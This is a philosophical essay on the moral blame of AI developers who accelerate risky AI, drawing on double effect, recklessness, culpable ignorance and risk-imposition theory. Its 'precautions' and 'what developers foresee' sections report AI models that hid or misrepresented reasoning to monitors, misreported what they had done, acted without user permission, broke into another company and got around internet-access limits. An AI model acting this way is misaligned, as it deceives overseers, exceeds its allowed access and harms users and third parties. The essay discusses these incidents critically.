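Most accelerators who caused a catastrophe would do so indirectly. The researcher's plan would work just as well without most of the eight billion people she puts at risk. A successionist who sets out to remove humans because they compete with AI for land and energy is an eliminative agent. It is harder to think of a realistic accelerator who would cause extinction as an opportunistic agent, but a company could cause smaller harms that way. If it releases a model that it knows gives dangerous advice, in order to learn from the accidents its customers have, it is using those customers, since it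 would learn nothing if there were no accidents.

Quinn's version has difficulty with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends. The soldier involves himself in the explosion for that purpose, so Quinn has to count this as direct agency, although most people think it admirable. Defenders of the traditional doctrine say that the soldier merely foresees his own death. The philosopher Shelly Kagan answered that if someone else had pushed him onto the grenade for the same purpose, we would certainly say that the pusher intended the harm. Quinn can perhaps reply that the soldier uses only himself, but the researcher cannot give that reply, because she also puts everyone else at risk.

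### Does intention affect what a person may do?

Some philosophers think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. Thomson thought it would be absurd to answer that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. The pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about these by examining his motives.

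T. M. Scanlon developed the objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguished whether an act is permissible from whether the person decided to do it in the right way, and thought that intentions bear directly on the second question but usually not on the first. In his view, intending a harm can show what is wrong with a person's reasoning, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

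Scanlon then has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. He argued that the ban on killing civilians has an exception for attacks that gain a military advantage by destroying things like weapons and factories, but not for attacks that work by frightening the population. On this view, bombing a town with no factory is wrong whatever the pilot intends, but even a pilot who hates the town's children may bomb it if it has a factory important enough to justify the deaths, although we should think very badly of him.

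Imagine two engineers who write the same code, one hoping to cure cancer and the other hoping that AI will get rid of humanity. If Scanlon is right, either both may do the work or neither may, and the difference between them lies in what we should think of them. Many people will find this hard to accept, but it is easier given that Scanlon allowed intentions to matter indirectly, because they help to predict what a person will do next. If a safety test gives a worrying result, the second engineer has a reason to hide it, so an employer who knew his aims would have a very good reason to keep him away from the project.

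One reply from defenders of the doctrine is that Thomson's pilot is asking about a single moment, when the two plans happen to coincide, and that Bratman's tests will distinguish the plans over a longer period. "You may attack the factory, but you may not attack the children" is sensible advice that the pilot can follow without examining his motives. This reply works well for plans that unfold over time, as the development of AI does, but Scanlon can account for the same cases by saying that the two pilots end up doing different things.

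Another reply is that intentions do sometimes seem to make an act wrong. A landlord who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her, but a landlord who sends her the same letter because somebody else applied first does not. Such examples make it hard to claim that intentions never affect permissibility, though they do not show that intentions affect it in cases of killing.

William FitzPatrick (2003) gave a more conciliatory reply, arguing that the doctrine should concern the justifications available for an act and not the pilot's actual motives. The pilot may drop the bombs if destroying the factory would justify the deaths as a side effect, but not if the only available justification is that killing children would demoralise the enemy. This version preserves the difference between means and side effects while conceding most of Thomson's objection. It is probably the most plausible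 version of the doctrine.

The researcher's good intentions do little to show that she may accelerate AI. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, her intentions bear on what we should think of her but not on whether her work is permissible. Even if their opponents are right, her intentions remove one possible objection to the work, and she still has to meet condition 4.

### Equal expected harms

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reject the doctrine for the simpler reason that the children die in either raid. When results are uncertain, many consequentialists multiply the size of each harm by its probability to get an expected harm. A one in a hundred chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. On this view, taking that chance is as bad as carrying out a plan that is certain to kill 80 million, even if the person taking the chance hopes that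 no one will die and the planner wants every one of those deaths.

This combines two claims, that intended and unintended harms matter equally and that a harm's importance is proportional to its probability. One can accept either without the other. Defenders of double effect deny the first, usually by appealing to pairs like the two bombers, where the results are the same but the acts seem different. Ordinary moral judgment gives them some support. In a replication of an earlier study with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online, *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Bhattal, Keung and colleagues) found that people judged actions moderately less harshly when the harm was a by-product, by a little under half a standard deviation. A consequentialist can reply that this common preference is mistaken.

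The disagreement matters less for AI than one might expect, because a person can believe that intention matters a great deal and still think that accelerators have an enormous amount to justify. Suppose, following Quinn, that an intended death needs more benefit to justify it than an unintended one (ten times as much, to pick an illustrative number). The 80 million expected deaths would then need as much justification as eight million intended ones.

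Consequentialism does not reliably support the critics either. A consequentialist who believes faster AI will save more lives than it endangers will approve of it. One who thinks a universe of happy AIs would be better than a universe with humans has no principle against aiming at human extinction. The traditional doctrine of double effect, by contrast, forbids killing humanity as a means to any good result.

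### What people call intentional

People who argue publicly about whether AI leaders are harming people intentionally may not use "intentionally" the way philosophers do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, randomly gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

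The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, but 82% of those who read about the harm said he caused it intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped the environment intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a military story, in which a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill moves his soldiers into or out of enemy fire. Of those who read about the harm, 77% called it intentional, compared with 30% for the help. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, average blame for the harm was 4.8 and average praise for the help was 1.4.

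These were small samples of people who happened to be in a park, but the result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two successful attempts. One was part of Many Labs 2, a large international project, and found a somewhat stronger effect than the original. The other was part of *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, for which Cova, Strickland and colleagues organised replications of 40 studies, about 70% of which succeeded.

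The best evidence so far comes from a German study, *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder 2026), which put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people. In the harm version 90.5% called the effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the help version. The gap was considerably smaller among first-generation immigrants, though still large. Managers were slightly more likely than other people to say that the chairman did the harm intentionally.

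At least one study failed to replicate the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote 16 new scenarios, gave each to 26 Iranian university students, and did not find the effect in any of them. Groups of 26 are small, but a gap as wide as the one Knobe found would normally still show up. The new stories, the language or the students may explain the difference.

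Most people who say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally do not think that he was trying to. In a later experiment with 63 people, described in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe asked some of them whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" and others whether it was his "intention" to harm it. In the harm story, 87% said yes to the first question and 29% to the second. Hugh McCann asked people both questions together and found a wider gap, 80% and 12%, as Knobe and Burra report in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*.

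Philosophers disagree about why this happens. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. On Richard Holton's explanation, people are not making a mistake, because knowingly violating a norm is enough to violate it intentionally, while intentionally complying with a norm requires trying to comply.

Moral disapproval seems to affect whether people describe a side effect as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may be more inclined to say that he intended the death than if he had done it to save five lives, even though the death is no more part of his plan in one case than in the other. This is awkward for the doctrine of double effect, which requires us to establish what a person intended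 before we judge whether the act was wrong.

It also affects what we should make of the claim that AI leaders "mean" to do harm. Two readers with the same beliefs about what the leaders want may disagree about whether they are endangering people intentionally, because one thinks that racing to build AI is indefensible and the other thinks that it will save millions of lives. Their answers would tell us little about the leaders' plans. Saying that the leaders "mean to" do harm also sounds more like saying that they have an intention to harm than that they harm people intentionally, and most people in Knobe's later experiment did not attribute that intention even to the chairman. The chairman is easier to accuse than most AI executives, because he knows that the harm will happen and says that he doesn't care, while many AI executives say that they care a great deal and speak of a chance of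 disaster. Critics can use these executives' own statements to support the claim that they knowingly put people at risk. To say that they mean to cause a catastrophe, critics would need evidence of a plan that requires one.

Critics can assign blame without the stronger claim. In the German study, 110 people read about the harm and said the chairman did not bring it about intentionally. They still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 6 (the most severe blame).

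## Recklessness, negligence and culpable ignorance

Most people accelerating AI don't intend a catastrophe and aren't sure that one is coming. If they are at fault, it is for taking a risk they know about or for failing to notice one. Criminal lawyers have had to define these faults carefully, because the same killing can be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on what the killer was thinking.

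### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures to copy. It is not itself the law anywhere, but it has had a great deal of influence, most of all, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), through its provisions on states of mind. The Code distinguishes four. When someone causes a harmful result, she acts:

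- purposely, if causing that result is her conscious object;
- knowingly, if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it;
- recklessly, if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it, and in doing so falls grossly short of how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation;
- negligently, if she ought to be aware of such a risk but is not, and her failure to notice it falls grossly short of the care that a reasonable person would take.

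These states of mind form a scale. If a law requires recklessness, purpose or knowledge also satisfies it, so someone who kills on purpose can be convicted of reckless killing. If a law specifies no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough.

This section uses the scale as a rough guide to moral blame, not to predict what a court would do. A court would need a law that covers the act and proof that the defendant caused the harm. The scale also works only for people whose conduct is otherwise alike. A man who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger for fun is merely reckless, but many people would think him much worse than a nurse who kills on purpose by giving a dying patient a lethal dose at his request.

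### Five developers

Imagine five developers who do the same work on the same kind of powerful model.

| Developer | What the developer thinks | State of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur | Wants a world without humans and builds AI to bring it about | Purpose |
| Beth | Is sure that her work will lead to catastrophe, and builds for the profit she can make first | Knowledge |
| Colin | Puts the chance that his work will lead to catastrophe at 15%, and hopes it won't | Recklessness, if the risk is unjustified |
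| Diane | Has never looked into whether her work is dangerous | Negligence, if a reasonable person would have looked |
| Edward | Studied the question carefully and put the chance at one in a million | Probably none of the four |

Arthur acts purposely even if he expects to fail. A saboteur who thinks his bomb has a one in twenty chance of going off is still trying to kill people.

Beth resembles Anscombe's man who pumps poisoned water for his wages, but the law hardly distinguishes her from Arthur. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the scale, calls the difference between intent and knowledge narrow and says that knowledge is enough for most crimes. Few real people are probably like Beth, since money is little use to someone who expects to die with everyone else. But a person who expected the disaster after her own lifetime might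 reason as Beth does.

Acting knowingly requires practical certainty, so if Beth's estimate fell to 70%, she would be reckless, like Colin. Recklessness therefore covers a very wide range of probabilities, and two reckless people can differ greatly in how much blame they deserve.

Colin's 15% is slightly less than the chance that the man with the revolver fires the bullet. Under the Code, the nature of a risk matters as well as its size, so odds that would be acceptable for a broken arm may be far too high for the death of everyone. Disregarding a risk here means going ahead in spite of it, which Colin can do without being callous and even while worrying about it.

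Diane has heard colleagues mention extinction over lunch, but she assumed it was science fiction and never read the arguments. Suppose instead that she suspects the arguments are good and avoids them because she likes her job. She is then wilfully ignorant, and much closer to Colin, because she has noticed a danger and gone ahead. Drake Thomas mentioned negligence and wilful ignorance together when he conceded that many laboratory staff may be at fault, but wilful ignorance is usually much worse.

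If Edward's study was honest and competent, he is not to blame even if a catastrophe follows. He still has to justify the 8,000 expected deaths implied by his estimate, but anyone who expects AI to save many more lives than that can do so easily. It is hard to know whether he really studied the question, since he may have read only the critics who were easy to refute. He should also ask himself whether he would have resigned if his estimate had been 15%, because people tend to check a conclusion less carefully when their salary depends on it.

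### When ignorance excuses

Someone who puts arsenic in a guest's tea, reasonably believing it is sugar, is not to blame for the poisoning. Diane did not know that her work was dangerous either, so anyone who blames her has to explain why her ignorance does not excuse her.

Most later writers start from the analysis in Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). In her example, a doctor harms a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He does not know the danger, but would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith distinguished the harmful treatment from an earlier "benighting act", here the failure to read the journal, which kept him ignorant. If he is to blame for that failure, his ignorance is culpable. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not fully excuse what a person goes on to do, but Smith doubted that the doctor deserves any blame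 for the treatment beyond what he already deserves for neglecting his journals.

The fault must also be connected to the harm in the right way. In another of Smith's cases, an executive asks his secretary to collect the office staff's blood types for his daughter's science project, and she reads a spy novel instead. A colleague then has an accident and bleeds to death because nobody knows his blood type. She should have done what she was asked, but nobody could have foreseen that a death would follow. Daniel Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, contrasts the secretary with a Dr Adams, who declines to look at a patient's records, knowing that records often list allergies, and then gives him a medicine to which he is fatally allergic. Diane is more like Dr Adams, because the arguments she never read were about the danger in question.

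Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that tracing blame back in this way leads much further than people expect. Diane is to blame for her dangerous work only if she is to blame for not knowing it is dangerous. People cannot decide at will what to believe, so she is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for something she did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping a talk on AI risk. But if she saw nothing wrong with skipping the talk, she is to blame for skipping it only if she is to blame for seeing nothing wrong with it, and we have to look for a still earlier fault. The search can end only at something she did while fully aware that, all things considered, she ought not to do it.

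Rosen concluded that we can hardly ever know that someone is to blame, because such occasions are so difficult to identify. He did not conclude that nobody ever is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* quotes his contrast between a person who does what she still judges to be wrong and an ordinary weak person, who loses confidence in the judgment when the time comes to act. An engineer might join an AI company with misgivings and lose them over a year of good pay and interesting problems. It would be hard for anyone, including her, to tell whether she ever acted against her own clear judgment.

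The argument excuses many more people than Diane. Rosen applied it to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts. Colin knows about the 15% but thinks he is justified in taking the risk. Arthur thinks a world without humans would be an improvement. Neither believes he is doing wrong, so Rosen's principle excuses them both unless their moral mistakes result from a wrong they knowingly did. Few defenders of accelerators will want to rely on an argument that also excuses Arthur.

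Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, avoid this result by arguing that blameless ignorance of facts excuses people in a way that moral ignorance does not. Arthur knows exactly what his plan would do to people, and we blame him for not caring. Colin could be mistaken in either way. If he wrongly believes that the world would be in even more danger without his work, his mistake is factual. If he wrongly believes that he may risk eight billion lives for a large enough benefit, his mistake is moral and does not excuse him.

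Other philosophers have weakened Rosen's requirement of knowing wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes Alexander Guerrero's view that a person can be blameworthy even if she only admits that her action might well be wrong, because morally we should act with restraint when we are unsure what harm we may cause. This would apply to many thoughtful accelerators. Thomas, for example, saw a one in four chance that working at Anthropic was a horrible mistake.

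William FitzPatrick thought that ignorance can be culpable even if the person never suspected they were wrong. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely believes that his methods are acceptable. In FitzPatrick's view, Potter is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to know better, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. Neil Levy objected that Potter sees no reason to question his outlook, so we cannot reasonably expect him to. The objection has less force in Diane's case, because she only has to read something that her colleagues keep mentioning, not rethink her whole morality.

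The main rival to Rosen's view requires only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. In *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, Clarke discusses H. L. A. Hart's example of a workman mending a roof in a busy town who throws slates into the street, never thinking to check whether anyone is below, and injures someone. Clarke thinks the workman can be to blame without any earlier, more conscious fault, because he was able to look and his failure to think of it fell below a standard that applied to someone with his abilities in his situation. Clarke adds that we have reason to suspect a theory of responsibility if it implies that much of our ordinary practice of blaming people is mistaken.

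A person also need not have been able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini argue that it is enough if she could have foreseen harm of that general type. This matters for AI because people who doubt the danger often ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone. The workman does not need to know who will walk past, and Diane does not need to know whether an AI would use a virus or something nobody has thought of. She only needs to be able to foresee that people might lose control of a system much more capable than they are, and that a great many of them might die.

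Miller raises a problem for the foreseeability view. A boy called Jon throws his brother's chocolate bar over the fence, and the neighbour's dog eats it and dies. Jon could have foreseen the death, because he knew that the dog lived there and that chocolate is bad for dogs, but he did not connect the two facts. Suppose he had thought about the consequences as much as anyone could ask of him and had still missed this one. The foreseeability view would blame him for the dog's death, although his ignorance was blameless. One must then either hold that people are to blame only for harms they actually foresee, or accept, as Clarke does, that someone can be to blame for acting in ignorance without being to blame for the ignorance.

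Edward could be in Jon's position if he had the evidence of danger in front of him and worked through it conscientiously but drew the wrong conclusion. It seems unfair to blame him, since he did everything we ask of people who do dangerous work, but that doesn't excuse Diane, who did none of it. Reasonable foreseeability is therefore the better standard for careless people, provided it allows for honest mistakes made after real care. Rosen's argument is hard to refute step by step, but it is more plausible that one of its steps is mistaken than that a workman who never looks down is blameless. The dispute may not matter much in practice for developers today, because someone who has worked at an AI company in 2026 has almost certainly noticed the warnings and will probably remember deciding whether to take them seriously.

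### What developers say they foresee

Some developers have spoken publicly about the dangers they expect. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic confirmed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said that researchers still had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

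In a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that the companies had struggled to control in tests, including some that hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

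Hubinger's statement is good evidence of Hubinger's own beliefs. Marks was well placed to form an impression of senior staff's views, but he did not conduct a survey. Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark. Perhaps the executives worry about superintelligence in general but not enough about the models they already have.

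People who make such statements cannot claim they were unaware of the danger. But estimating the total risk from AI is different from estimating the risk that one's own work creates. A firefighter may think there is a 10% chance that the town will burn down without believing that he is endangering it. Colin's 15% counts so heavily against him because it is about the results of his own work. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every company, and his job is to reduce the danger. To show that he is reckless, a critic would have to show that his work adds to the danger, for instance by helping Anthropic build more powerful models. This argument is easier to make about people who share his estimate and run the training of those models.

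### Does candour make a developer look worse?

On the scale, Colin may be reckless while Diane is at most negligent. This seems to reward people for not thinking about the danger and punish those who are honest about it, since executives who call the danger real would deserve more blame than rivals who call it nonsense.

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing what people say with what they believe. Suppose the heads of two companies both privately put the risk at 15%. One publishes the figure, and the other tells reporters that the risk is negligible. They are equally aware of the danger, so they are equally reckless if the risk is unjustified. The second has also lied. Admitting a belief makes it much easier to prove, but it does not make anyone more blameworthy for acting despite it.

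A third company head might really believe that the risk is negligible because he has never allowed his staff to investigate it. His low estimate does little to excuse him. If he forbade the investigation because he was afraid of what they would find, he is wilfully ignorant and almost as blameworthy as the other two.

The remaining puzzle is how Colin compares with someone like Diane, who never suspected anything. Suppose a driver sets off knowing that his brakes may fail, and his neighbour sets off without ever having had hers checked. Most of us think he is more at fault than she is, even though their cars are equally dangerous. That judgment seems right, and it applies to Colin too if nothing justifies the risk he takes. But because Colin knows about the danger, he is better able than Diane to do something about it. If he uses what he knows to make his work safer, or warns people who can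 then protect themselves, he may deserve less blame than she does. Warning people is not enough on its own, however, just as a driver who tells others that his brakes are faulty should still stop the car.

If critics blame only the developers who admit to the danger, other developers will learn to keep quiet about it. It would be better to ask those who dismiss the risk to show how they reached their conclusion.

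### When experts disagree

Yann LeCun and other respected scientists think the fear of extinction is misplaced. An accelerator might argue that nobody can be to blame for taking a risk when experts disagree about whether it exists.

The officer's mistaken advice excused the gardener who rang the local fire station before lighting her fire. If she had rung three stations and two had told her not to light it, the third station's advice would not have excused her. Disagreement among experts is as good a reason to doubt that an activity is safe as to doubt that it is dangerous. Suppose that Diane finally looks into the question and finds two experts whom she trusts equally. One puts the risk at 20% and the other at 0.1%. If she averages their estimates, she gets about 10%, which puts her in much the same position as Colin.

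Many machine learning researchers worry about catastrophic harm from AI. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of them in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Such answers are rough guesses about something nobody has experienced, so the exact figure does not mean much. But someone accelerating AI who puts the chance at nearly zero should be able to explain why so many people in the same field are wrong.

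Edward may have such an explanation. An expert who has examined the arguments herself need not always defer to her colleagues, and science would suffer if experts always did. Her confidence excuses her only if she reached it honestly, and she should remember that the experts who disagree are just as confident. A junior engineer who lacks the training to judge the arguments has a weaker excuse for dismissing the danger, but a stronger one for relying on her company's safety team, as long as she has no reason to think the company ignores the team.

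### Do precautions reduce fault?

News broke on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

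Precautions can reduce fault by making the risk smaller, as when a gardener keeps a hose beside the fire. They also affect whether the risk is justified, since a danger that one could easily have removed is hard to justify. They are also evidence of a person's attitude, especially when they require a sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a major release the day before its annual developer conference, which suggests that the company took the test results seriously.

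But a precaution counts only against the risk it reduces. Shelving the model protected users from an assistant that might deceive them or exceed its instructions, but it did much less to reduce the risk that a model could escape human control inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release. In one, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

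OpenAI also paused some of its work twice, and these pauses did more to address the risk of catastrophe than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did, because they dealt with the stage at which people might lose control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had critical cyberattack abilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got around its limits on internet access. But a company that is careful with each model may still be wrong to build the next one. OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra in late August, and after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra it planned to work on the safety of future models that it expected to be more capable still.

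A company's precautions are evidence of what it knows. After OpenAI shelved one model for deceiving its users, it could not plausibly say that it had no idea a later model might do the same. But it would be perverse to hold that decision against the company. American courts similarly do not generally accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly because they do not want to discourage repairs. OpenAI should get credit for the risk it removed, but it should still have to justify the risk that remains.

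### What "unjustified" leaves open

Colin knows about the risk and would agree that it is substantial, but under the Model Penal Code he is reckless only if it is also "unjustifiable". The drafters added that word because people sometimes take very serious risks for good reasons. The Hawaii State Legislature quotes their example, another surgeon whose dangerous operation is the patient's best chance. The drafters wanted a jury to weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the person. They admitted they could not say how much risk is too much without begging the question. In the end, the jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

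According to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, whether someone knew of a risk depends on his own state of mind, but the risk is justified only if a reasonable person would have taken it. Colin's sincere belief that his reasons are good enough therefore does not settle whether the risk is justified. Calling him reckless already implies that it is not, so his critics must first show that neither the cures he hopes for nor the likelihood that someone else would build the same models is a good enough reason to take a 15% chance with everyone's lives.

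## Exposing everyone to a risk they have not accepted

Suppose Colin, who puts the chance that his work will lead to catastrophe at 15%, ends his career without one. His models have helped cure several diseases, and nobody has died. He has still engaged in risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If risk imposition wrongs people only when the harm occurs, Colin has wronged nobody. He could also tell his critics today that they are complaining about something that will probably never happen.

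### Wronging people without harming them

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines an engineer deciding whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She doesn't reinforce it, and it holds. If right and wrong depended only on what happened, she would have done the right thing, which is hard to believe. Hansson adds that on this view people could hardly ever know beforehand what they ought to do, and we need ethics largely to guide action.

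Whether she wronged the driver is a further question. In another version of the revolver case, the man with one bullet fires at a stranger who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never learns what he did, so she is no worse off. But if she did find out, she could reasonably feel that he had done something to her, not just that he had been reckless near her.

John Oberdiek argued in 2009 that imposing a risk on people takes away some of their safe options. If you bury a mine in a field, I can no longer cross it safely, even if I never tread on the mine. Other philosophers, such as Stephen Perry, deny that a risk is in itself a harm, and the sleeping stranger seems to support them, since she lost no option she was going to use. But people can violate a right without doing harm. Someone who lets himself into my house while I am away, takes a nap and leaves everything as he found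 it has violated my rights, although I am no worse off. The same is plausibly true of the man with the revolver, and of Colin if nothing justifies his 15%. Colin's risk is also harder to avoid than the mine, because I can walk round the field but nobody can move out of range of a superintelligent AI.

### Why the right cannot be absolute

Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk. The right is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it. He does not make it absolute, because people are allowed to drive even though driving slightly raises the risk that they will kill someone. An absolute right would forbid driving and almost everything else people do, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

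One solution is to say that very small risks do not violate the right. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that people who believe in strong rights think stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights, so it is unclear how they could regard some risks as too small to count. Hansson replies that a slight chance of a large harm need not be treated like a slight harm, but he finds no basis in theories of rights for deciding which risks are small enough.

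Another solution is to let people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both solutions, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless there is an adequate account of the threshold. Endörfer is more hopeful about compensation, as a compromise between banning useful but risky activities and leaving their victims uncompensated. Compensation cannot work for human extinction, though it may work for car crashes.

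### Hansson's rule

Hansson reaches his own answer by testing a series of rules. The usual rule in risk analysis is that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. This allows a factory to make its neighbours ill as long as the rest of the country gains enough from its products. We could protect the neighbours by requiring that each person at risk gains more than she stands to lose. But a stranger's driving doesn't benefit me, so under that rule I could forbid him to drive, and he could forbid me.

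Hansson therefore considers whole practices instead of single acts. I gain from a system in which everyone may drive, even though I gain nothing from most individual journeys. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory that makes something only I use, while I live near one that makes something only you use. But a protected upper class might take nearly all the benefits of such a system, leaving the workers who do the dangerous jobs barely better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage." He calls this proposal preliminary.

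The risks of driving are acceptable because drivers impose similar risks on one another and share the convenience. AI development is much less reciprocal, since a fairly small number of people put eight billion others at risk, and those others impose no comparable risk on them. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decisions about it. The head of an AI company belongs to all three groups, while a farmer in Malawi is just as exposed but may or may not benefit and has no say in the decisions.

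The risk also probably does not work to everyone's advantage. A man with a year to live who hopes that AI will cure him might gladly accept Colin's 15% risk. A healthy child has much more to lose and could probably wait for the cures.

An accelerator could reply that AI belongs to a larger system, technological progress, which has exposed people to new dangers for centuries and made nearly everyone better off. Hansson does not explain how broadly to define a system, which is a weakness in his rule. But the reply works best for dangers that a society can survive, such as a factory explosion, because later progress can then make up for the harm with better medicine and safer factories. A system that let every promising project take a 15% chance of human extinction would not last long enough to benefit people much.

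### The taxi driver's question

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

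Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He finds three differences and thinks they all give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. First, the driver knows the odds of the jump, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Second, much more is at stake with AI, since GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion people could die instead of four people. Third, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

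He is clearly right about the lack of permission. The lack of reliable odds also counts against Altman if Häggström is right that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The higher stakes support his case less clearly, because the possible benefit has grown along with the possible harm. Someone who expects AI to save hundreds of millions of lives could argue that the benefit has grown more.

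OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. As with the engineer's bridge, this does not show that the decision to release it was right, or even that the risk was very small. A model with a 1% chance of destroying the world would leave it intact 99 times out of 100.

### The Trinity test

Häggström describes an earlier case in which people knowingly risked ending life on Earth. Before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Most thought it probably would not, and three of them studied the problem more closely. They concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. The test went ahead in July 1945.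 We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this for certain.

The report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so nobody overruled its last sentence when deciding to go ahead. But if three experts still had doubts afterwards, there was presumably some doubt before the test. Häggström sees a resemblance between the 1946 report and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed.

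The Trinity test doesn't help defend AI companies. The people who ran it took such a risk, but that doesn't show that they were entitled to, and they had excuses that the companies lack. They were at war, and they could not consult the public without revealing the bomb to the enemy. The physicists could also use well-understood laws to calculate whether burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for the behaviour of a superintelligent AI.

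### Tiny chances of enormous harms

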